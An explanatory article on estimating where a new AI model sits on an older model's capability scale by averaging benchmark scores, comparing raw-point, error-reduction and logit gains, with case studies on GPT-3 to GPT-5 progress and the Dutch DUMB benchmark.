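# Placing a New AI Model on an Older Model's Scale by Averaging Benchmark Scores

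## How a new model is placed on an older model's scale

AI developers compare language models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmarks relevant here score each model from 0% to 100%. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while in SWE-bench Verified a model has to change the code of real software projects so that a set of tests passes. A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a table comparing its scores with those of the developer's previous model. When Anthropic (2026) presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large jump on many benchmarks over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model.

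Such a table lists a dozen or more separate differences but gives no single figure for the overall difference between the models. Two organisations publish scales that would supply one. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general capability that it fits statistically to scores on many benchmarks. METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

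Both take time to appear. METR has to run its own tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model enters the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that if a model is missing, the group is most likely still collecting scores for it. So a new model can have many scores but no official position.

When a new model has no METR result, people estimate one from its benchmark scores. Donahue (2026) did this for Mythos Preview in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic published the model's results. Donahue fitted a curve to 19 older models and estimated about 16 hours, compared with the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6. The more common method needs only two older models and simple arithmetic.

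### The calculation

The estimate starts from a reference model, an older model that already has a position on the scale. The person making the estimate then

1. finds the shared set, meaning the benchmarks on which all the compared models have scores;
2. averages each model's scores over that set;
3. subtracts the reference model's average from the new model's;
4. converts the gap into units of the scale.

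The set of shared benchmarks is often much smaller than the tables suggest, because developers report different benchmarks for different models. Donahue counted 27 benchmarks with scores from at least four of the models that METR had measured, and Mythos Preview had a score on only six of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth.

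The scores in the set should also come from comparable tests. A model's result depends partly on the software that gives it tasks and tools, and Ho and colleagues warn that results from outside sources generally do not share the same set-up. Donahue found that developers' own scores averaged only about 1.1 percentage points higher than other people's measurements. But when Donahue computed a capability scale from each kind of score, the two scales differed by roughly 6 to 11 points, and mixing the two kinds of score gave unstable estimates.

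Some benchmark results are not percentages. An Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, has no natural 0% or 100%. Epoch AI leaves such benchmarks out of the ECI. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis keeps one in its own index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Anyone who averages a table by hand has to exclude these benchmarks or invent a similar rule.

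Averaging usually means taking the arithmetic mean, in which every benchmark counts equally. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes this as the default in test suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and repeats the standard complaint that the mean combines improvements that may not be comparable. The mean is convenient because subtracting one model's average from another's gives the same result as averaging their differences on each benchmark.

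### Why one reference model is not enough

Suppose the new model averages 9 percentage points more than the reference model. Whether that is a large improvement depends on the benchmarks. On an easy set, where the reference model already averages 90%, 9 points is nearly all the room left. On a harder set, an ordinary release might add as much. The reference model sets the starting point on the scale but does not determine how many scale units a percentage point equals. Similarly, a thermometer marked only at water's freezing point needs a second mark, such as the boiling point, before anyone can read degrees from it.

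The second mark here is an older model that also has a position on the scale. Its scores on the shared set show how many percentage points went with a known distance, and the rest is proportion:

position of new model = position of reference model + (new model's gain over the reference ÷ reference model's gain over the older model) × distance between the reference and the older model on the scale

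If the new model gains as much over the reference as the reference gained over the older model, it is placed as far above the reference as the reference is above the older model. If it gains half as much, it is placed half that distance above the reference. Both gains must be measured on the same shared set of benchmarks, because otherwise their ratio would also reflect differences between the benchmarks.

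Ho and colleagues ran into the same problem in their statistical model, which gives every AI model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. They could add any constant to all of these numbers, or multiply them all by any factor and adjust the rest of the model to match, and it would fit the data equally well. They therefore had to choose a zero and a unit by convention. Epoch AI sets both for the ECI by fixing the scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI points out that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

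Ho and colleagues suggest an informal version of the same idea that does without the scale, in which people who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 think in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". Their estimates put GPT-4 at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so o1-mini was about half a jump better than GPT-4. They are not very happy with the unit, because few people could say which tasks a system two jumps beyond today's best would manage, and it is unclear how far people should trust their own sense of the distance between two models.

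A gap in points can also be converted into months. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points corresponds to about six months of progress at the frontier. Any error in the gap carries over into this estimate, which also assumes that the trend has held.

The proportion has two weaknesses. First, it extends a straight line through the two older models past the reference model, where neither provides any evidence. Second, it divides by the reference model's gain over the older model, so when that gain is small, an error of a point or two in either model's scores changes the result a great deal.

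### Three ways to count a gain

So far, a gain has meant a difference in percentage points. Two alternatives give more weight to gains near 100%. In both, q is the reference model's score on one benchmark and p is the new model's, written as fractions between 0 and 1.

The *percentage-point gain* is p − q.

The *relative error reduction* is the share of the reference model's errors that the new model removes:

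(p − q) / (1 − q)

The *logit gain* is the difference between the two logits, where

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of success. A model that scores 90% succeeds nine times for each failure, and one that scores 95% succeeds nineteen times. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the logarithm, which stretches score differences near 0% and 100%.

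| Measure | 5% → 10% | 50% → 55% | 90% → 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Relative error reduction | 5.3% | 10% | 50% |
| Logit gain | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The three steps are equal in percentage points. Epoch AI used raw points to compare successive GPT models, but conceded that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. Measured by error reduction, the step from 90% to 95% is five times as large, because it removes 5 of the 10 remaining errors rather than 5 of 50. In logits it is about 3.7 times as large. Error reduction and logits treat the step in the first column, from 5% to 10%, very differently. It removes only 5 of 95 errors, but it doubles the model's successes, and in logits it equals the step from 90% to 95%.

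Researchers who test forecasting programs have long used error reduction, which they call a "skill score". The forecasting benchmark *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) scores each program against a naive one that repeats the last observed value. A score of 0 means no improvement on the naive forecast, and 1 would mean a perfect forecast.

Theory gives a reason to use logits. Ho and colleagues assume, as Epoch AI does in the ECI, that a benchmark's score follows an S-shaped logistic curve as capability rises, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. If so, the logit of the score rises in a straight line. The slope varies by benchmark, but it is the same for the new model and the reference model on any one benchmark, so it cancels when one model's gain is divided by the other's. This leaves the ratio of their gains in capability, which is the number the conversion needs. Ratios of raw points or error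 reduction do not have this property. The argument depends on the assumption that a single number describes a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification.

Logits also fail at extreme scores, since a model that solves every task has infinite odds of success and therefore an infinite logit. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots anticipate what users need, avoids this by smoothing, which adds a small constant to the counts of successes and failures before taking the ratio. Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. These fixes are conventions, and the choice affects the result. Capping a perfect score at 99.9% gives a logit of 6.9, while capping it at 99% gives 4.6. Error reduction has a similar problem, since it is undefined when the reference model makes no errors.

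### Saturation, floor and ceiling

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when strong models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines this statistically: the top models' scores differ by no more than measurement noise, and the best score is close to the maximum possible. The paper treats clustering at a low score as a separate condition, stagnation, because the benchmark can still separate better models. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

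The *chance floor* is the score that random guessing earns, which is 25% on questions with four options. A model that scores 62.5% on such a benchmark is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The *ceiling* is the highest score a model can actually reach. Faulty tasks can hold it below 100%, for example when a hidden test checks for a detail that the instructions never mention. The ceiling matters most for the two measures that stretch the top of the range. If a reference model scores 96% and a new one scores 97%, the new model has removed a quarter of the errors, or half of the avoidable errors if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

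Where both limits are known, the remedy is to rescale:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes this treatment. It puts the error rate in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43%, so the ceiling was 57% and a raw score of 40% counts as about 70% (40/57). Ceilings are seldom that clear. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. That would suggest a ceiling near 70%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. Faults can raise scores as well as lower them, because some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions.

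### An invented example

In this invented example, an older model is at 140 on some scale and the reference model is at 150. Both have scores on four benchmarks, A to D, and so does a new model that has no position on the scale yet.

| Model | Scale | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 140 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 92% | 60.5% |
| Reference model | 150 | 90% | 65% | 35% | 96% | 71.5% |
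| New model | ? | 95% | 75% | 55% | 97% | 80.5% |

The new model scores 9.0 raw percentage points above the reference model, which scored 11.0 above the older model. The new gain is 0.818 times the previous one. The reference model is 10 points above the older model on the scale, so the new model is 8.2 points above the reference model, at 158.2.

Measured by error reduction, the new model makes 50%, 28.6%, 30.8% and 25% fewer errors than the reference model on the four benchmarks, an average of 33.6%. The reference model made 50%, 30%, 18.8% and 50% fewer errors than the older model, an average of 37.2%. The ratio of the first average to the second is 0.903, which places the new model at 159.0.

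In logits, the new model gains 0.747, 0.480, 0.820 and 0.298, an average of 0.586. The reference model had gained 0.811, 0.619, 0.767 and 0.736, an average of 0.733. The ratio of the new model's average to the reference model's is 0.799, which places the new model at 158.0 on the older model's scale.

The three methods agree to within about a point. On a scale that rises 14 points a year, all three would put the new model seven or eight months ahead of the reference. It would be easy to take that agreement as a sign that the estimate is sound. The same calculation on parts of the table gives a different impression:

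| Benchmarks used | Raw points | Error reduction | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 158.2 | 159.0 | 158.0 |
| A, B and D | 155.5 | 158.0 | 157.0 |
| C only | 163.3 | 166.4 | 160.7 |
| D only | 152.5 | 155.0 | 154.1 |

### What can move the answer

Four things can move it: the weighting, the choice of benchmarks, saturation and the reference model.

The weighting determines how much each benchmark contributes to the total. Benchmark C accounts for 56% of the new model's summed gain in raw points, 35% in logits and 23% in error reduction. A plain average of percentage scores gives every benchmark the same weight, but those with a lot of room left for improvement produce the large differences and so dominate the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* points out that a developer that wants to top a ranking by average score can train on the test sets where the most points are available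 and stop once the total covers its deficit. Explicit weights make the problem visible but don't remove it, because someone still has to choose them. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives four categories of test 25% each, and within them it counts one benchmark of office work at 15% and another at 5%.

In the example, the choice of benchmarks affected the estimate more. Without C, the hardest of the four benchmarks and the furthest from saturation, the estimate in raw points falls from 158.2 to 155.5. With C alone, it rises to 163.3. At 14 points a year, that is the difference between less than five months of progress and more than eleven. Using logits narrows the range to between 157.0 and 160.7, and the estimates would all agree if the scores followed logistic curves with one capability per model. Estimates from real scores vary with the choice of benchmarks too. Donahue also predicted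 the time horizon of Mythos Preview from each of the six available benchmarks separately. The predictions ranged from 5.4 hours, using GPQA Diamond, to 18.1 hours, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. Four of the six fell below the 12 hours that METR had measured for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview had beaten every earlier model in the data on all six benchmarks.

When a benchmark is nearly saturated, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose benchmark D has 200 tasks. The new model's 97% is then 194 solved tasks, and two more would make it 98%. Those two tasks raise the estimate by 0.2 in raw points, from 158.2 to 158.4, by 1.4 in logits, and by 1.7 in error reduction, to 160.7. Chance alone produces a two-task difference, because the standard error of the difference between two models scoring around 96% on 200 tasks is nearly 2 percentage points. Logits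 and error reduction give proper credit for difficult gains near the top, but they also magnify the noise there. Raw points are steadier but give those gains almost no credit. Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range of capability. This suggests giving D little weight or leaving it out, whichever method is used.

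The reference model enters the calculation twice, since its scores are subtracted from the new model's and also set the size of the unit. An unusual score therefore distorts the estimate in two ways. If the reference model were especially strong at what C tests and had scored 45% there instead of 35%, with its position still at 150, the new model's gain would shrink, the unit would grow, and the raw-point estimate would drop from 158.2 to 154.8. Real models have such strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A Gemini reference model would probably make the estimate for a new Claude model too high if the shared set were full of coding tests.

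With error reduction, the estimate also depends on which model is the starting point. Measuring the other two models against the older one lowers the estimate from 159.0 to 155.5, using the same twelve scores. The estimates in raw points and logits do not change, because those gains add up. Percentage reductions in error do not, because halving the errors twice removes 75% of them, not 100%. *fev-bench* (2025), another forecasting benchmark, avoids this problem by averaging the ratios of errors with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so the ranking of models does not depend on the baseline. Taking the logarithm of each ratio before averaging also solves the problem here, giving 158.6 from either starting point.

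## Comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 by raw percentage points

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Much of the press found GPT-5 disappointing. New Scientist took GPT-5's modest gains as a sign that AI progress was slowing down, and Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects similar judgments from other outlets and argues against them. Epoch AI calculated how the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 compared with that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

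Epoch AI had no usable set of benchmarks shared by all three models, so it measured the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on different benchmarks. With a shared set, the comparison would be the calculation described above, with GPT-4 as the reference model and GPT-3 as the older one. For each step, Epoch AI chose benchmarks that people in AI cited widely between the two releases, preferring those on which the earlier model had struggled, and subtracted the earlier model's score from the later one's. It called the approach naive and said that it was trying to capture "perceived progress". It found that both steps brought dramatic improvements.

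### Why the three models had no shared set

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and GPT-5 came out more than five years after GPT-3. Most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored above a trivial level were therefore no longer useful by 2025. OpenAI's o3, released a few months before GPT-5, had reached 93% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

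Newer benchmarks have the opposite problem, because older models score close to zero on them or were never tested on them. Obsolete found a GPT-4 score for only one of the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite index, and that score was for a later version of the model.

The table below shows two benchmarks from each period. The MMLU and HumanEval scores are examples that Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, gave to Obsolete. The other scores come from *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* and *GPT-5*, two pages of Epoch AI's benchmark database. Mock AIME is a set of practice problems modelled on an American school mathematics competition.

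| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Gain, GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points higher | 42 | at most 14 |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% | 67 | 26.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | no score | 36% | 86% | unknown | 50 |
| Mock AIME | no score | 1% | 91% | at most 1 | 90 |

Each pair of benchmarks measures only one of the two steps well. Anyone who uses only the first two rows will conclude, as New Scientist did, that GPT-5 was the smaller step. The last two rows alone would make GPT-4's gain look small. GPT-4 scored 1% on Mock AIME, so it cannot have gained more than one point there over any earlier model. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so if GPT-3 had done no better than guessing, it would have scored about 25%, and GPT-4's gain would have been about 11 points.

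Even on the old benchmarks, the result depends on how gains are measured. Epoch AI conceded that raw points undervalue gains near 100%, such as a rise from 90% to 95%, and GPT-5 could only improve on MMLU and HumanEval near the top of the range. On HumanEval, GPT-4 removed 67% of GPT-3's errors and GPT-5 removed 80% of GPT-4's, so GPT-5 made the larger improvement by share of errors removed, even though it gained fewer points.

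Measuring each step on the benchmarks of its own period avoids these distortions, but the two gains are then no longer in the same unit. Fifty points on GPQA Diamond and 42 points on MMLU measure different things, and the scores alone give no way to convert between them.

### Choosing benchmarks on which the earlier model did badly

The largest possible gain on a benchmark is 100 minus the reference model's score. A successor can gain at most 10 points if the reference model scored 90%, but up to 60 if it scored 40%. A rule that favors benchmarks with low reference scores therefore allows larger gains, whichever new model is tested.

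MMLU and GPQA Diamond are both multiple-choice tests with four options. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, up from GPT-3's 44%, and GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4's 36%. The gain on GPQA Diamond is 8 points larger only because the starting score was lower.

The rule is still reasonable, because a score of 95% for the earlier model can rise by at most five points, and including many such benchmarks would push every estimate towards zero. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes the same reasoning applied within a single benchmark. The MATH dataset has 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, and Epoch AI runs only the 1,324 at level 5 because models had not yet saturated them. This was sensible, but Epoch AI had therefore already selected the harder problems before anyone compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 on the benchmark.

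Epoch AI applied the rule to both steps, so both gains are inflated, and some of the inflation should cancel in the comparison. It may not cancel exactly, because "struggled" covers scores from 44% on MMLU to 1% on Mock AIME.

A low starting score also doesn't guarantee a large gain. GPT-5 scored 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, so its gains over GPT-4 on them can't exceed 25 and 10 points. The average gain therefore depends heavily on which hard benchmarks are included. On GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME alone, the average gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 70 points, compared with 54.5 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU and HumanEval. Adding the two harder tests lowers the GPT-5 average to at most 44. Both sets are defensible lists of prominent benchmarks that were difficult for GPT-4, but the step to GPT-5 is larger than the step to GPT-4 on the first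 set and smaller on the second.

A score near zero also doesn't show how weak the earlier model was. With a score of 1%, GPT-4 may have been just short of solving Mock AIME problems or nowhere near it. If scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, a fairly small improvement can take a model from 1% to 91% on a benchmark with a steep curve, while the same gain on a benchmark with a gentler curve would take a much larger improvement.

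### Regression to the mean

Low reference scores cause a second, less obvious distortion. A model can score badly on a benchmark because it is weak at the material or because it was unlucky on that run.

Suppose a reference model would average 40% on each of six benchmarks over many runs. In a single run it scores 33%, 36%, 39%, 41%, 44% and 47%, which is about the spread that chance produces with 100 tasks per benchmark. The new model would average 60% on each, so the real gain is 20 points everywhere. Someone who keeps only the three benchmarks where the reference model did worst starts from an average of 36% and reports a gain of 24 points. If they reran the reference model on those three, its average would probably return to about 40%, because its low scores were due to chance. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Testing the new model more carefully does not remove the error,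 which is in the reference model's scores.

Sampling noise alone probably caused very little distortion for GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at around 2–3%, whereas GPT-4's scores on the six percentage benchmarks on its page range from 1% on Mock AIME to 95% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. A few points of luck therefore hardly affect which benchmarks count as difficult. A rough calculation from those six scores puts the expected overstatement on GPQA Diamond at well under one point. The distortion becomes serious when the candidate benchmarks are of similar difficulty, as in the invented example, or when someone can choose among several scores for the same model.

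Mistakes in testing the reference model are more worrying than chance errors, because a larger benchmark does not reduce them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an extreme case. Chandak and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate seven papers reporting that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, had improved the reasoning of language models. They found no improvement, because the papers' scores for the models before this training were far below those already on record. Favoring benchmarks with low reference scores will tend to select for such errors. Epoch AI could not rule them out entirely, because it took some of its scores from leaderboards and from release announcements, in which developers choose what to publish.

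### Standing in for the first GPT-4

Epoch AI could not obtain a score for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on three benchmarks of the second period, so it used the earliest version it could get. This was an incremental update from June 2023 for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and a more substantial update, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, for Mock AIME.

Epoch AI reasoned that these substitutes gave a loose lower bound on the gain. If the later version is better than the original, it scores higher, which makes the measured gain to GPT-5 smaller.

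The lower-bound argument assumes that the later version of GPT-4 is at least as good as the original, which looks doubtful for the June 2023 version. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* reports GPQA Diamond scores of 31% for the June version and 36% for the March original. The gain to GPT-5 is then 55 points from the June version and 50 from the original, so the supposed lower bound is higher than the gain from the original. The June version also did slightly worse on MMLU (82% against 86%) and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (90% against 92%). The 5-point difference on GPQA Diamond could still be chance, since the standard error of a difference between two such scores is around 3.5 points. But because the June version may be worse, the gain measured from it is only an estimate, not a lower bound. The same doubt applies to MATH Level 5, where Epoch AI used the same version.

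Mock AIME is safer. The original GPT-4 scored 1% there, so no substitute could have started more than one point below it.

The newer model's score can be uncertain too. On SWE-bench Verified, Obsolete compares 2.8% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo with 65% for GPT-5, while Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 74%. The gain is 62 or 71 points, depending on which GPT-5 score one uses.

Errors of this size cannot explain gains of 50 to 90 points. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at difficult science questions, competition mathematics and repairing software, and this part of Epoch AI's conclusion is secure. But the errors are large enough to matter when judging which step was larger, where the competing averages were 70, 54.5 and 44.

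### Was the second step smaller?

Epoch AI compared its benchmark gains with METR's time horizons, which come closer to a common measure for all three models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR derives them by fitting a curve for each model that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a human expert. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon isn't capped at 100, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

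METR's 2025 time horizon estimates were 9 seconds for GPT-3, a little over 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36 and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a factor of 25, and judged both improvements consistent with the long-term trend.

The time horizon grew slightly faster per month in the second step than in the first, although Obsolete concedes a relative slowdown. In the first step it grew by a factor of 36 in 34 months, doubling about every 6.6 months. In the second it grew by a smaller factor, 25, but in only 29 months, doubling about every 6.2 months.

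The order of the two factors also changed when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR did not retest GPT-3, partly because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that lets the model use tools.

| Estimates used | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
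|---|---|---|
| 2025 estimates for all three models | 36 times | 25 times |
| January 2026 estimates, with the old one for GPT-3 | 23 times | 61 times |

The second row mixes two sets of tasks, so its first factor is less reliable than its second. It is easy to mix them by accident, because Epoch AI's page for GPT-4 still has the 2025 estimate, 5 minutes 22 seconds, while its page for GPT-5 has a newer one, 3 hours 23 minutes. Dividing the newer estimate by the older one gives a factor of 38, which is not the ratio for either set of tasks.

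Each estimate is also very uncertain. METR's January intervals run from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the first GPT-4. Pairing the opposite ends of the two intervals gives factors from 17 to 300. A proper interval for the ratio would be narrower, but it would still be rash to say that 61 is reliably more than 23 or 36. A March analysis by METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. The percentage-point comparison has the same weakness, though METR's scale is better.

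So neither the time horizons nor the benchmark gains show which step was larger. The claim that progress had slowed by GPT-5 has even less support. It rested largely on MMLU and HumanEval, where GPT-5 had little room to improve, and on a comparison of time horizons that ignored the shorter interval between releases. Epoch AI instead found that the best score on the ECI had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the acceleration in April 2024, roughly midway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

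## Scoring Dutch language models by error reduction against a baseline

In *DUMB*, de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2023) introduced the Dutch Model Benchmark, a suite of nine Dutch language tasks, and scored models by relative error reduction against one fixed older model. This method gives more weight to gains near 100%. The older model, their "baseline", is a reference model, but they used it only to rank models and did not convert the result to another scale.

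The 2023 ranking is out of date, because newer models have long superseded the 14 it covers. All 14 are encoders, which turn text into numbers for a classifier and do not write text. *RobBERT-2026* (Delobelle, 2026) tested a new Dutch encoder, a successor to one of the 14, on three of the benchmark's nine tasks, but reported plain scores without error reduction. The 2023 ranking is still useful here because anyone can recompute it from its 126 scores and see what the formula does.

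### The formula and the ranking

A plain mean assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on every task. De Vries and colleagues expected scores of about 95% on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word with its grammatical class) and only about 70% on causal reasoning (choosing which of two sentences is causally related to a third). One point removes a fifth of the errors on the first task and about a thirtieth on the second. They therefore averaged each model's relative error reduction over the n tasks, with q as the baseline's score and p as the model's:

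average error reduction = (1/n) × sum of (p − q) / (1 − q)

The formula adds up percentage-point gains, weighting each by 1/(1 − q), where q is the baseline's score on that task. The weights differed more between tasks than the expected scores implied. The baseline scored 97.8% on tagging and 62.0% on causal reasoning, so a point on tagging counted about 17 times as much as one on causal reasoning.

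De Vries and colleagues chose BERTje, the first Dutch pre-trained language model, as the baseline. They argued that any newer or larger model should beat it to be worth using. They trained each model further on each task, searched for the best settings, and averaged five runs with different random seeds. The last column below shows the plain mean of each model's nine scores.

| Model | Language of training text | Average error reduction | Plain mean |
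|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 large | English | 15.7% | 80.3% |
| XLM-R large | many | 14.4% | 78.4% |
| mDeBERTaV3 base | many | 12.8% | 78.9% |
| RobBERT 2022 | Dutch | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| RobBERT v2 | Dutch | 1.6% | 76.2% |
| BERTje (baseline) | Dutch | 0% | 76.1% |
| XLM-R base | many | −0.3% | 75.2% |
| DeBERTaV3 base | English | −1.6% | 75.3% |
| mBERT | many | −5.8% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa large | English | −14.1% | 73.3% |
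| RobBERT v1 | Dutch | −16.3% | 72.7% |
| RoBERTa base | English | −25.6% | 71.5% |
| BERT large | English | −35.1% | 70.2% |
| BERT base | English | −42.8% | 69.4% |

An English model came first on a Dutch benchmark, which De Vries and colleagues attribute mainly to how its developers trained it. They also used a regression on language, model type and size to estimate that a large Dutch DeBERTaV3, which did not exist, would reach 38.0%. The regression had only 12 observations, and the estimate has a standard error of 10.8.

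The plain mean ranks the models in almost the same order as error reduction does, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. The distances between models change much more. In raw points, DeBERTaV3 large is 11 times as far above BERTje as RobBERT 2022 is, but in error reduction it is only 4.4 times as far. This matters a great deal when placing a new model on a scale, because that calculation uses the ratio of two gains.

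First place also depended on a single test, and the choice of benchmarks again mattered more than the weighting. On causal reasoning, which had 500 questions with two options each, DeBERTaV3 large scored 75.4% and XLM-R large scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing. Without that task, XLM-R large leads by 19.4% to 13.2%, and it also leads on the plain mean.

### A loss can outweigh every gain

A model can remove at most 100% of the reference model's errors, but it can add far more than that. On sentiment analysis (deciding whether a book review is positive or negative), the reference model, BERTje, scored 93.3% and BERT base scored 79.6%. BERT base made three times as many errors, so its error reduction was −204%. This one task accounts for 53% of BERT base's average deficit in error reduction, compared with 23% of its deficit in raw points.

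A poor result can lower a model's average more on tasks where BERTje, the reference model, did well. A model that guessed on causal reasoning would score about 50% and get an error reduction of −32%, because BERTje was not far above guessing. A model that guessed on sentiment analysis would get about −646%. Eight of the 13 other models did worse than BERTje overall, so much of the ranking is in the negative range, where the measure has no useful lower limit.

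### The winner can change with the reference model

BERTje is one of many possible baselines. With XLM-R large as the baseline, DeBERTaV3 large gets −1.8% and so ranks below it. With DeBERTaV3 large as the baseline, XLM-R large gets −5.2%, so the order reverses even though both calculations use the same 18 scores.

The fault comes from taking an arithmetic mean of ratios, and it can occur with only two benchmarks. Suppose model X scores 20 and 80, and model Y scores 40 and 40. Dividing Y's scores by X's gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% better. Dividing X's scores by Y's instead gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so X looks 25% better.

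fev-bench uses the geometric mean because it avoids the contradiction. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of values by the sum of their reciprocals, gives a third result.

| Mean of the scores | X | Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 40 | X |
| Geometric | 40 | 40 | neither |
| Harmonic | 32 | 40 | Y |

Engineers compared computers by dividing each machine's running times by those of a reference machine and averaging the ratios. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) concluded that the arithmetic mean of these ratios is misleading and that the geometric mean is the right one. The course text *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios, so the reference machine cancels out when two machines are compared.

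The top two models in the DUMB ranking are practically tied when compared by the geometric mean of the error ratios. DeBERTaV3 large makes 1–2% fewer errors than XLM-R large, whichever is the reference. The geometric mean also lessens the sentiment problem but doesn't solve it, as the task's share of BERT base's deficit falls from 53% to 41%.

### What the geometric mean costs

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". He reused one of Fleming and Wallace's examples, in which processor Y takes 10 units of time on one program and 80 on another, and processor X takes 20 and 40. With the programs weighted 60% and 40%, Y averages 38 units and X averages 28, so Y is slower. The weighted geometric means are 23.0 for Y and 26.4 for X, which makes Y look faster. Smith argued that a computer's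 user waits for the total time, and the geometric mean is not proportional to it. He recommended adding up the times before dividing by the reference machine's result.

That rule also works for errors. BERTje got an average of 23.9% wrong across the nine tasks and DeBERTaV3 large got 19.7% wrong, a reduction of 17%. Changing the reference model can't reverse the order of the models, because they are always ranked by their plain mean. But this also removes the extra weight that de Vries and colleagues wanted to give improvements near 100%.

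Smith judged an average by what quantity it stands for, and this is a good test for AI benchmarks too. The arithmetic mean is the chance that the model solves a task drawn at random from a randomly chosen benchmark. If a user retries each kind of task until it succeeds, the harmonic mean is the average number of successes per attempt. Model X above would need 5 attempts on average for the first kind and 1.25 for the second, 6.25 in all, while Y would need 5. The geometric mean of two success rates has no similar meaning.

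A single score of 0% also makes the whole geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, and scores just above zero have nearly as much influence. Across ten benchmarks, a rise from 1% to 2% on one of them raises the geometric mean by 7%, the same as a rise from 40% to 80%. Error ratios have the same problem with perfect scores, which leave no errors and so make the mean zero.

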